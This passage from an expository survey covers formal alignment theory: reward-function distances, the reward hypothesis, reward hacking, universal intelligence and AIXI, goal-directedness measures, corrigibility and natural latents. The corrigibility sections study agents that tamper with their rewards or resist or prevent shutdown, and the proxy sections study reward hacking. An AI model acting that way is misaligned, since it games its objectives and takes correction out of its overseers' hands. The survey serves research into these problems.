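An inferred reward function will rarely be equivalent to the true one, so researchers need a measure of how far off it is. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses among three tasks with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Rewards of 10, 30 and 50 rank policies the same way, while rewards of 0, 2 and 1 would lead the robot to choose the second task instead of the third, even though they are much closer to the true rewards.

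Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that remove the irrelevant differences before comparing anything:

1. Remove potentials and shifts between chance outcomes. In the example, a potential can only add the same amount to all three tasks, so it is enough to subtract the average. This gives (−1, 0, 1), (−20, 0, 20) and (−1, 1, 0).
2. Divide by a measure of size, such as the largest absolute value. The second list becomes (−1, 0, 1), and the others stay the same.
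3. Measure the distance between the results, for example by the largest difference. The second reward function is at distance 0 from the true one, and the third is at distance 1.

The distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds *regret*, which is the true return lost by switching to a policy that the other reward function ranks at least as high, divided by the gap in true return between the best and worst policies. With the third reward function, for example, the robot might swap the third task for a coin toss between the first two. Both options are worth 1 under that function, but the true return per choice falls from 2 to 0.5, a regret of 75 per cent. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any STARC distance in a given environment, the worst-case regret lies between two constant multiples of the distance.

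They also prove that any other distance with both bounds agrees with theirs up to constant factors. The proof is easy because two distances that are each within constant factors of the same regret must be within constant factors of each other. Showing that STARC distances satisfy both bounds was harder. Still, a designer would ask for these bounds before seeing any formula, so the result is a better reason to trust the definition than many uniqueness theorems are. A designer who wants a distance that doesn't depend on the environment needs something else. EPIC, an earlier distance built for that purpose, lacks these guarantees.

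As with the constants in Kolmogorov complexity, the constant factors can change which of two candidates counts as closer to the true reward. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Changing how the STARC distance measured size and distance raised its correlation to 0.873, so experiments can help choose between versions when the theorem does not settle the choice.

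### Which goals a reward can express

These results assume that the goal is a reward function. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is the claim that all goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues state what must be true of a goal for it to be expressed this way.

A goal can be treated as a set of preferences among histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and among lotteries over histories. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, some utility function on histories represents them. The reward for each step can then be defined as the change in utility it brings, but this reward may depend on everything that happened before. Letting reward depend on the whole history gives nearly the same freedom that allowed a twitching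 robot to count as a utility maximizer.

For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1, which depends only on t. (One can express strength without numbers: A beats B by as much as C beats D if a coin toss between A and D is as good as one between B and C.) Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold if and only if

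u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t·h is the history that starts with t and continues with h. The reward r is unique up to a positive scale factor.

This remaining freedom excludes potentials because the preferences cover histories of every length, including the empty one, and a potential would change how histories of different lengths compare. In Skalse and colleagues' catalogue, comparisons of fragments rule out potentials in the same way. How far the reward is unique therefore depends on what people are asked to compare.

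Some ordinary goals violate the fifth axiom, such as requiring a security guard never to use the same route twice in a row. The right route is better after the left one, and the left is better after the right. Adding one step at the start therefore reverses the preference, which multiplying by a positive factor cannot do. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that no reward based only on the latest step can express some tasks. Designers can solve the guard's problem by including the last route in the state. Similarly, including the agent's earnings so far works for some goals that penalize risk, where the best action depends on those earnings.

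Other goals violate the utility axioms. Suppose a delivery firm wants as many deliveries as possible with at most one parking fine a day on average. It prefers a plan with 50 deliveries and one fine to a plan with 80 deliveries and two fines. If a coin toss decides each morning whether the firm opens, the averages become 25 deliveries with half a fine and 40 deliveries with one fine, so the firm prefers the second plan, a reversal that the independence axiom forbids. A firm that would never accept extra risk of injury for faster delivery violates continuity instead. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that dropping continuity leads to lists of rewards compared in order of priority. Optimal policies for these lists keep many of their usual properties, unlike optimal policies under constraints such as the limit on fines. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement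 Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must also deny that goals can be incomparable, as justice and mercy may be.

The theorem also depends on an assumption about how preferences among histories determine preferences among policies, a link that *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) emphasizes. Under Bowling and colleagues' version, two policies that produce the same histories are equally good. The theorem therefore does not cover the goal of a designer who cares how a robot *would* treat an intruder, even if none ever comes.

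Even the independence axiom can vary in scope. Agents with a bonus for acting randomly seem to violate it. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the axiom only to chance in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. The bonus then follows from the axioms.

### Proxies that cannot mislead

Designers usually have to train with a *proxy*, a reward function that only approximates what they want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks one policy above another when the true reward ranks them the other way round. This seems a natural requirement, and it allows a proxy to ignore some distinctions that the true reward makes.

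In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot just chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way round.

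If the robot can act at random, the two-room proxy that looked safe can rank a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 under both the true reward and the proxy. Cleaning all three rooms with probability 40 per cent, and otherwise none, is worth 1.2 under the true reward but only 0.8 under the proxy.

The same construction shows that almost every proxy is hackable. Mixtures of the best and worst policies cover the whole range of values under both rewards. Cleaning only the attic is as good as a mixture with a one-third chance of the best policy under the true reward, but a one-half chance under the proxy. Any mixture between these two, such as one with a 40 per cent chance, is better than cleaning only the attic under the true reward and worse under the proxy. To rule out such disagreements, every policy must be as good as the same mixture under both rewards, so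 the two rewards must rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove, by a different argument, that this also holds when the agent cannot commit to a mixture at the start and has to randomize separately in each state. The only other unhackable pairs are those in which one of the rewards treats all policies as equally good. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't add any more unhackable pairs.

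For finite sets of policies, the paper states that an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward exists whenever at least two policies differ in how often they visit states and take actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this claim. With only two policies, a proxy that isn't indifferent must rank them either the same way as the true reward or the opposite way. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The 2026 paper also proves a similar impossibility result for world models, which are learned simulations of an environment, and finds no such exception for finite sets.

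Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers can't safely reward a narrow task, such as washing dishes, and leave out the rest of what people value, because the narrow reward is always hackable as a proxy for those broader values. But they also call their definition arguably too strict, since it counts a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as a failure even if training would never find it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability doesn't show whether the policy that results from training is good, bad or catastrophic. The disagreement between the rewards can be small, as in the cleaning example, where it concerned a fifth of a room.

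*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker standard. It uses a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy gets. If the base policy tosses a coin to decide whether to clean each room, it cleans 1.5 rooms on average. The two-room proxy then meets the standard, because optimizing it gets at least two rooms cleaned. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this standard and proves that its repaired reward functions meet it. However, if the base policy is a careless driver, a reward function can meet the standard and still lead to bad driving.

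These definitions all take the true reward as given. The theorems establish which reward functions are interchangeable with it, and they hold even if the true reward is for making the house dirty. To find out which reward people have in mind, researchers need data and a model of how people's choices reflect their goals, and Skalse and colleagues point out that real people rarely fit the models in their catalogue. If a smoker wants to quit but keeps smoking, a method that assumes optimal choices will infer a preference for smoking, and more data will only strengthen that inference.

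## Measures of intelligence and goal-directedness, and definitions of corrigibility

The theorems about reward functions assume that an agent has a goal and can pursue it. Alignment researchers have also proposed formal measures of how capable an agent is and how strongly it pursues a goal, and formal definitions of what it means for an agent to accept correction.

### Intelligence as an average over environments

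Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, and boil them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, an environment is any computable process that exchanges signals with the agent and pays it rewards that never total more than 1. A maze, a card game and an auction can all be environments. The intelligence of an agent π is

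Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ on a chosen universal machine. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor. For example, people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits these numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

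The formula ranks simple cases sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can do only one thing, and a crude program that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards scores higher. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that uses the formula's weights as its initial beliefs about which environment it is in, updates them on what it observes, and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, since K is not computable. AIXI's top score is not evidence for the formula, because Legg and Hutter derived the formula from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations.

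### Ten bits in an exponent

The invariance theorem guarantees that changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant. But K is an exponent in an environment's weight, so a constant of 10 bits can multiply or divide that weight by as much as 1,024.

Suppose only two environments matter, a maze with complexity 20 and an auction with complexity 25. The maze then has 32 times the weight of the auction, and an agent that is good at mazes scores higher than one good at auctions. On a second machine, the maze has complexity 28 and the auction 23. Neither complexity has changed by more than 10 bits, but the auction now has 32 times the weight and the ranking reverses. Legg and Hutter concede that a new machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

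Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the universal machine can bring AIXI's score close to the minimum. For AIXI as defined on some ordinary machine, there is an environment that gives zero reward forever after the first action AIXI would choose, and maximum reward forever after any other first action. A new universal machine can give this environment 1,023/1,024 of the total weight while adding only 10 bits to the description length of every other environment. When scored on the new machine, the original AIXI gets at most 1/1,024, while any agent that starts with a different action gets at least 1,023/1,024, however foolishly it acts afterwards.

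A bad machine can also ruin AIXI's own behavior, so the problem would remain even if AIXI used the same machine that measures its intelligence. Suppose the machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. AIXI will then follow the policy unless the rewards it expects from doing so are close to zero. It never learns that departing would go unpunished, because it would have to depart to find out. If the task is to predict bits and the policy gets one in three right, AIXI will do the same, which is worse than tossing a coin. On such a machine, even an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible intelligence.

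Solomonoff's method of predicting sequences uses the same kind of weights but depends much less on the choice of machine. For a computable sequence, changing the machine adds only a bounded number of errors. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so the data eventually correct a bad starting point. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never get the data it needs to correct one.

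AIXI was also considered optimal in the sense that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every agent is optimal in this sense, because for any agent some environment rewards exactly its choices and punishes the alternatives. They conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a machine.

### Attempts at repair

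An obvious remedy is to allow only machines that can imitate an ordinary machine, and be imitated by it, with short translation programs. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), objects that the ordinary machine must still be chosen. The remedy also may not exclude the bad cases. The machine that threatens AIXI can run ordinary programs with about 10 extra bits. The program that lets an ordinary machine imitate it has to describe the machine and the policy, but this program may also be short, since a policy such as "do nothing" takes very little to describe.

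*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) instead requires symmetry between rewards and punishments. If rewards can be negative, an agent that seeks punishments exactly as another seeks rewards should get the opposite score. A second condition, which looks weaker, is that an agent should score zero if its actions don't change when rewards and punishments are swapped. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that the two conditions are equivalent. If a coin toss at the start decides whether an agent or its opposite will act, the resulting mixture treats rewards and punishments alike, so it scores zero by the second condition. The mixture's score is also the average of the two agents' scores, so those scores must cancel.

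Symmetry is a reasonable requirement, but it leaves most of the choice open. A machine can satisfy it by giving each environment the same weight as its mirror image, but symmetry doesn't determine how much weight each pair gets.

Another theorem in the same paper makes the choice of machine look even more important. Under mild conditions, any measure that averages over environments equals, up to a constant factor, an agent's performance in a single environment. This environment behaves as if one of the others had been drawn at random at the start, with probabilities given by the weights, without the agent being told which. Choosing a machine therefore amounts to choosing a single environment in which to test every agent.

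*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the score depends almost entirely on environments of at most 100 bits of complexity, although almost all environments are more complex. It proposes a different way to compare agents. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) goes further, arguing that any claim about software alone is subjective because the software's behaviour depends on what interprets it.

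There is some evidence that the problem is milder in practice. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the formula into a test by using random programs for a simple machine as environments. Agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and this held after several small changes to the machine. But they tried only this machine and its close variants, so their results provide little evidence about machines with a different design.

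One could also welcome this dependence on the choice of machine. Alexander and Hutter suggest that different machines might measure different kinds of intelligence, so that a machine on which chess is simple would measure chess ability. This is a sensible use of the formula, but it means abandoning a single universal measure. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, still treat AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence. They grant that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest training a system on as much data from interesting sources as possible, which requires someone to decide which sources are interesting.

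### How goal-directed is a mouse?

A capable agent is more worrying if it pursues goals of its own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute a goal to a system to the extent that this helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. In the paper's running example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be at either end. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and heads towards it 80 per cent of the time.

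1. **State a decision and a goal.** The decision is which way to go. The goal is a utility function that gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. **Model every level of competence.** For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it, meaning the one with the highest Shannon entropy. With two directions, this is simply a mouse that heads for the cheese with some fixed probability. With more options, the probability of each one is proportional to e^(βu), where u is its expected utility and β is the level of competence.
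3. **Pick the model that predicts best.** The test is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the mouse did. The 80 per cent model wins, with 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. **Subtract the result of pure guessing.** A model that gives each direction a probability of one half gets ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because neither pattern is likely to be an accident.

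If the goal is unknown, one can take the highest score over a whole class of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. Both scores fell as the agent acted at random more often. Enlarging the target region also lowered the score for the stated goal, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent still headed for the nearest squares of the region.

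### Meeting requirements without being unique

MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure has three properties they wanted:

- **Scale.** Changing the unit or the zero point of the utility function doesn't change the score.
- **Bounds.** The score is zero for purely random behaviour. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of options added up over all decisions, when the behaviour is uniquely best or uniquely worst for the goal.
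- **Influence.** The score is zero for any goal that the decision can't affect.

The scale property rules out a simpler method, which would put the utilities straight into the formula in step 2 with β fixed at 1. Under that method, doubling all the utilities would make a mouse that always gets the cheese look more goal-directed, although the doubling shouldn't matter.

But the three properties don't single out this measure, because another measure also has them all. It is the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the agent achieves, multiplied by the maximum score. For an agent that does worse than random, the share of the possible worsening is used instead. We can compare the first mouse with one that has to find the cheese in one of eight tunnels, picks the right tunnel a third of the time, and otherwise picks at random among the rest.

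| Mouse | Maximum entropy goal-directedness | Share-based measure |
|---|---|---|
| Two directions, right 80 per cent of the time | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Eight tunnels, right a third of the time | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The two measures rank the mice differently, so the three properties alone do not justify preferring the first. Dennett's idea gives a reason to prefer it, because only the first measures how well the goal predicts behaviour.

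MacDermott and colleagues have a uniqueness theorem, but it concerns step 2. In a Markov decision process, exactly one maximum-entropy policy achieves each level of utility, so the step has a definite answer for Shannon entropy. Maximizing a Rényi entropy instead will generally give different models and scores if the options have three or more different utilities, so the old dispute about maximum entropy matters here too.

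A theorem about intermediate goals provides better support. Suppose an action can affect next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's state. If we allow every possible utility function over each of the two states, the action is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An auditor therefore doesn't have to look arbitrarily far ahead to find evidence of a distant goal. This result isn't obvious from the three properties, and it is useful for the measure's intended purpose.

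Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, define goal-directedness differently, by comparing two ways a policy could have arisen. In the first, someone draws a reward function at random and finds a nearly optimal policy for it. In the second, someone draws the policy itself at random. A policy is more goal-directed the more likely it is to arise in the first way relative to the second, and they train a classifier to estimate this ratio. In small random environments, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed put, and policies that moved on scored higher. The measure doesn't require naming a goal in advance, but it does require choosing a distribution of reward functions, much as Legg and Hutter's formula requires choosing a machine. Xu and Rivera use several distributions, including one over reward functions that reward only a few states.

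### The eye of the beholder

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. Some of its examples are easy to answer. For instance, it points out that if there is no cheese in the corridor, wandering at random is as good a way for a mouse to pursue it as any other. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse a score of zero in that case, which seems right.

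Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about how goals are described is harder to dismiss. A mouse that runs down a corridor to some cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour fits all three. The number of possible descriptions grows quickly outside toy examples. A tennis player, for instance, may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. They add that, on Dennett's view, several interpretations of the same system can be equally good if each predicts well. A score would then describe how well a system fits a model and couldn't reveal a hidden property of the system.

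They also object, on practical grounds, that the causal diagrams behind the measure don't allow circular dependence, as when two mice compete for the cheese and each one's best move depends on the other's. The known alternatives quickly require too much computation.

A defender can accept the main argument and reply that the measure takes a goal, or a set of variables, as an explicit input, so nobody should read the result as a fact about the system alone. Correlation also depends on the choice of two variables, and that doesn't make it less objective. MacDermott and colleagues already describe their score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as people state the assumptions.

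This works well for judging how far a particular goal explains what a system does. It is less reassuring for a safety auditor who wants to know whether the system has any dangerous goal. Suppose a mouse always goes right, wherever the cheese is. It scores zero for getting cheese and 0.69 for ending up on the right, so an auditor who thought only of cheese would miss the goal. Adding more variables doesn't fully solve the problem, because if the auditor includes the mouse's own movements as a possible goal, every mouse that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score. The twitching robot that counted as a utility maximizer raised the same problem. The measure is explicitly relative to the auditor's choice of variables, which is harmless only if the auditor has chosen the right ones.

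### What counts as corrigible

Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015 and gave a list of requirements. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a corrigible agent should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause the button press, make sure any agents it creates are corrigible too, and otherwise pursue some utility function. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that the original idea was broader and also included not deceiving people and repairing safety measures that break.

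Later authors have kept some of these requirements and changed others.

| Definition | What the agent must do about shutdown |
|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues (2015) | Shut down when the button is pressed; neither prevent nor cause the pressing; pass these traits on to new agents |
| Carey and Everitt (2023) | Shut down on request; keep people informed enough to request it when it would help; make sure that shutting down does no harm |
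| Thornley | Shut down when the button is pressed; try neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing |
| *Revisiting the shutdown problem* | In specified circumstances, not try to prevent requests for shutdown; encouraging them is allowed |

These differences can change what an AI system is required to do. Suppose a system that runs a water plant realizes that its current plan will poison the town, and that its operator would press the shutdown button if told. Carey and Everitt's definition requires the system to tell the operator. The 2015 list forbids this if telling the operator counts as causing the button to be pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* dropped the ban on causing shutdown because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps *should* encourage people to stop it.

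### Whether any agent can meet the list

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, for agents that maximize a single stream of rewards, no reward function satisfies all five of Soares and colleagues' corrigibility criteria across a certain class of problems. In these problems the agent can, among other things, switch itself off and receive no reward from then on, or tamper with its rewards so that every later step gives more than twice the normal maximum.

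If the normal maximum reward is 1 per step and γ = 0.9, an agent that works without tampering can get at most 10 in total. An agent that tampers gets more than 18, even if it gets no reward on the first step, and one that switches off gets 0. This incentive to tamper depends on the agent valuing rewards that it has tampered with. An agent that judged the future by its original reward function would not have this incentive, though it might still resist being switched off.

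Other researchers try to avoid the problem by changing the agent's goals or preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* gives a method for making any goal corrigible, and reports that the result meets every requirement on its version of the 2015 list except the one about new agents, which needs an extension. Thornley deliberately gives up the completeness axiom and proposes agents with incomplete preferences, which don't rank a longer run of activity against a shorter one and so have no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) still describes designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

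A brief search for a proof that exactly one definition of corrigibility meets a list of requirements found only these constructions and the impossibility theorem. Such a proof would be of limited use while researchers disagree about whether an agent may encourage its own shutdown. The disagreement fits Byrnes's guess that corrigibility has no true name, but it could also mean that people need several concepts, such as one for obeying a shutdown button and another for keeping an operator informed.

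Corrigibility may not need an exact definition. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that it is a "broad basin", meaning that a roughly corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible because its errors get corrected. If he is right, designers could start with an imperfect definition and improve it later. *The Veto Variable* treats this as a rival to its own conjecture that AI systems will by default have settled goals rather than stay uncertain about them, and notes that no existing result decides between the two.

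## Natural latents: when two agents' concepts must match

A goal-directedness score depends on the variables the auditor uses to describe the world, and an AI system may use quite different ones. John Wentworth, who proposed the search for true names, and David Lorell have looked for conditions under which one agent's concepts must translate into another's. They call a concept that meets these conditions a *natural latent* and prove that any two natural latents for the same observations contain the same information.

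Agreement on predictions doesn't guarantee that two agents share concepts. In an example adapted from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice and Bob both predict a long list of numbers from 1 to 6. Alice models the numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob uses a big neural network whose workings nobody understands. They would offer the same odds on every bet, but only Alice's model explicitly contains the die's bias. The bias is a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. Alice wants to know, before anyone inspects Bob's network, whether it must also contain the bias in some form.

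### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the first hundred numbers and the next hundred. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

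The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are two well-separated regions. We can work out the temperature very precisely from either region alone. Once we know it, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region don't help us predict those in the other, because chaotic motion has wiped out every other connection. Both conditions hold only approximately, but the errors are tiny.

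Suppose a printer tosses a coin to choose red or blue ink, then prints two tickets in that colour, each with its own random number. The colour satisfies both conditions exactly, so it is a natural latent of the two tickets. The colour together with the first ticket's number is a mediator but isn't redundant, because the second ticket doesn't reveal that number. A latent that always has the same value is redundant but isn't a mediator, because it doesn't explain why the two colours match.

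### Why two natural latents must match

The main theorem is that any mediator M determines any redundant latent R. Suppose M left the colour of the tickets open, with even chances of red and blue. The tickets are independent given M, so their colours would differ half the time. But they never differ, so M must determine the colour. The same argument works for every R, because R is a function of each observation, and two independent quantities can't always be equal unless both are constant.

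Two natural latents therefore determine each other, since each is both a mediator and redundant. Alice may call the values "red" and "blue" while Bob calls them 0 and 1, but this freedom is as harmless as a choice of unit. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant latent, because it determines all the others. In Bob's network, any activations that mediate between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred must encode the die's bias, possibly along with other things. Any activations that we could work out from either hundred alone can't contain more than the bias. (With only a hundred rolls, both statements are approximate.)

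To handle approximate cases, the theorem needs error terms. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof of this kind, using entropy instead of Wentworth and Lorell's diagrams. The bound is

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

H(R | M) is the conditional entropy of R, the average uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows M. I(X₁; X₂ | M) is the mutual information between the observations that M fails to explain. One way to derive the bound is:

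1. Split the uncertainty H(R | M) into the part that learning X₁ would remove and the part that it would leave. The part it would leave is at most H(R | X₁).
2. The part it would remove is what X₁ reveals about R to someone who already knows M. This can't exceed what X₁ reveals to that person about X₂ and R together.
3. What X₁ reveals about X₂ is I(X₁; X₂ | M). Beyond that, it can reveal at most the uncertainty about R that X₂ leaves, H(R | X₂).

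*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* adds that almost the same derivation works with Kolmogorov complexity in place of entropy. The result then applies to particular objects, without a probability distribution.

Wentworth and Lorell work out the errors for a coin. Carol's coin has an unknown chance of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The chance of heads is a perfect mediator between the two batches. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second usually does too. If the second batch has 700 heads, the first almost certainly had a majority of heads, but if it has 500, the first majority could be either. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty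 about the first majority.

A rough check gives about the same figure. A batch of 1,000 tosses determines the chance of heads to within about 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only if that chance lies between 0.47 and 0.53. This has a probability of 6 per cent, and the uncertainty about the majority is then roughly 1 bit.

By the theorem, someone who knows the chance of heads has at most 0 + 0 + 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. Wentworth and Lorell's simpler formula counts the larger redundancy error twice and gives 0.12. The true value is about 0.04, so the bound is fairly tight. But this example has only a mediator and a redundant latent, not two natural latents. Carol can't tell from a majority of heads whether the coin lands heads 55 or 95 per cent of the time, so one batch would still help her predict the other.

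### Whether a weaker condition would do

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses. The main theorem gives her this if her latent is natural. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that her latent must be natural for the guarantee to hold. Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

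Redundancy is therefore better justified than many axioms, because someone who wanted translatable concepts would ask for a guarantee of translation before thinking of redundancy. But the proof relies on Bob being free to use a whole observation as a concept, much as the theorem about potentials in reward functions relied on allowing every environment. If Alice already knew that Bob explains coin tosses by an exact chance of heads, their concepts would match even though no batch of tosses determines that chance.

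### How far the guarantee reaches

Exact natural latents are rare. Wentworth and Lorell note that one exists if and only if the observations X₁ and X₂ meet two conditions. Redundancy requires some function of X₁ always to equal some function of X₂, which is a deterministic constraint between the observations. Mediation requires the observations to be independent given the shared value of those functions.

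A small amount of noise breaks the constraint. Suppose the printer uses the wrong colour for the second ticket once in a thousand times. Every combination of tickets is then possible, so the only functions that always agree are constants, and the exact natural latent no longer exists. The first ticket's colour is still a good approximate natural latent, because the second ticket leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about it.

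Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the observations. With the original printer, let X₁ be the two colours and X₂ the two numbers. These are independent, so the only natural latent is now a constant. The colour is no longer natural, even though the printer and everyone's predictions are the same. For a die, a single roll reveals little about the bias, so dividing 1,000 rolls into single rolls gives poor error bounds. Wentworth and Lorell recommend two batches of 500 instead. They assume that the agents can agree on a division, and they usually picture parts that are separate in space or time. That assumption is plausible for a gas, but natural latents are still unique only relative to a division, and the theorem gives no way to choose one.

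A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* worried that AI systems will learn from data that people can't learn much from. The reply was that Alice and Bob may learn from different sources and disagree about the rest of the world, as long as they make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. A further comment pointed out that the result concerns only latents that make X₁ and X₂ independent.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. Bob's network might store the colour in a form that takes years to decode, and entropy, like Kolmogorov complexity, does not measure computation time. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate would still have to figure out which words refer to which natural latents.

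The theorem also doesn't show that the concepts people care about are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give two pieces of evidence that minds tend to converge on the same concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could mean, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. But these networks mostly learn from human photographs and writing, so their agreement could come from shared data. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes natural latents as a fairly low-level tool and says that everyday concepts such as cars and trees will probably need several of them at once. In *Condensation*, Harwood (2026) explains a related theory that compares whole sets of latents.

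### Latents that contain noise

The main theorem concerns latents that the observations determine, which Wentworth and Lorell call *deterministic* natural latents. Their earlier, looser definition was of a *stochastic* natural latent, a mediator about which either observation alone gives as much information as both together. One example is the colour of the tickets together with the result of an unrelated coin toss. Either ticket shows the colour and neither reveals the toss, so seeing a second ticket adds nothing.

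The looser, stochastic definition does not guarantee uniqueness. Alice's latent could include one irrelevant toss and Bob's another, and then neither latent would determine the other. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) introduced the stricter, deterministic definition, which restores uniqueness. But stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data, because a researcher can look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. It would therefore be useful to know that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does.

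A reader of one of Wentworth and Lorell's posts gave the example of a mirror that fogs up at about the temperature where a person gets goosebumps. The temperature is then roughly a stochastic natural latent. Once we have seen the mirror, we learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, though we still don't know whether it is 5 or 10 degrees. The deterministic natural latent is whether the temperature is below the threshold. Another reader pointed out that the example works only if the two thresholds are nearly the same. If the mirror fogged at 15 degrees and goosebumps appeared at 10, we could learn something from the skin that we couldn't learn from the mirror.

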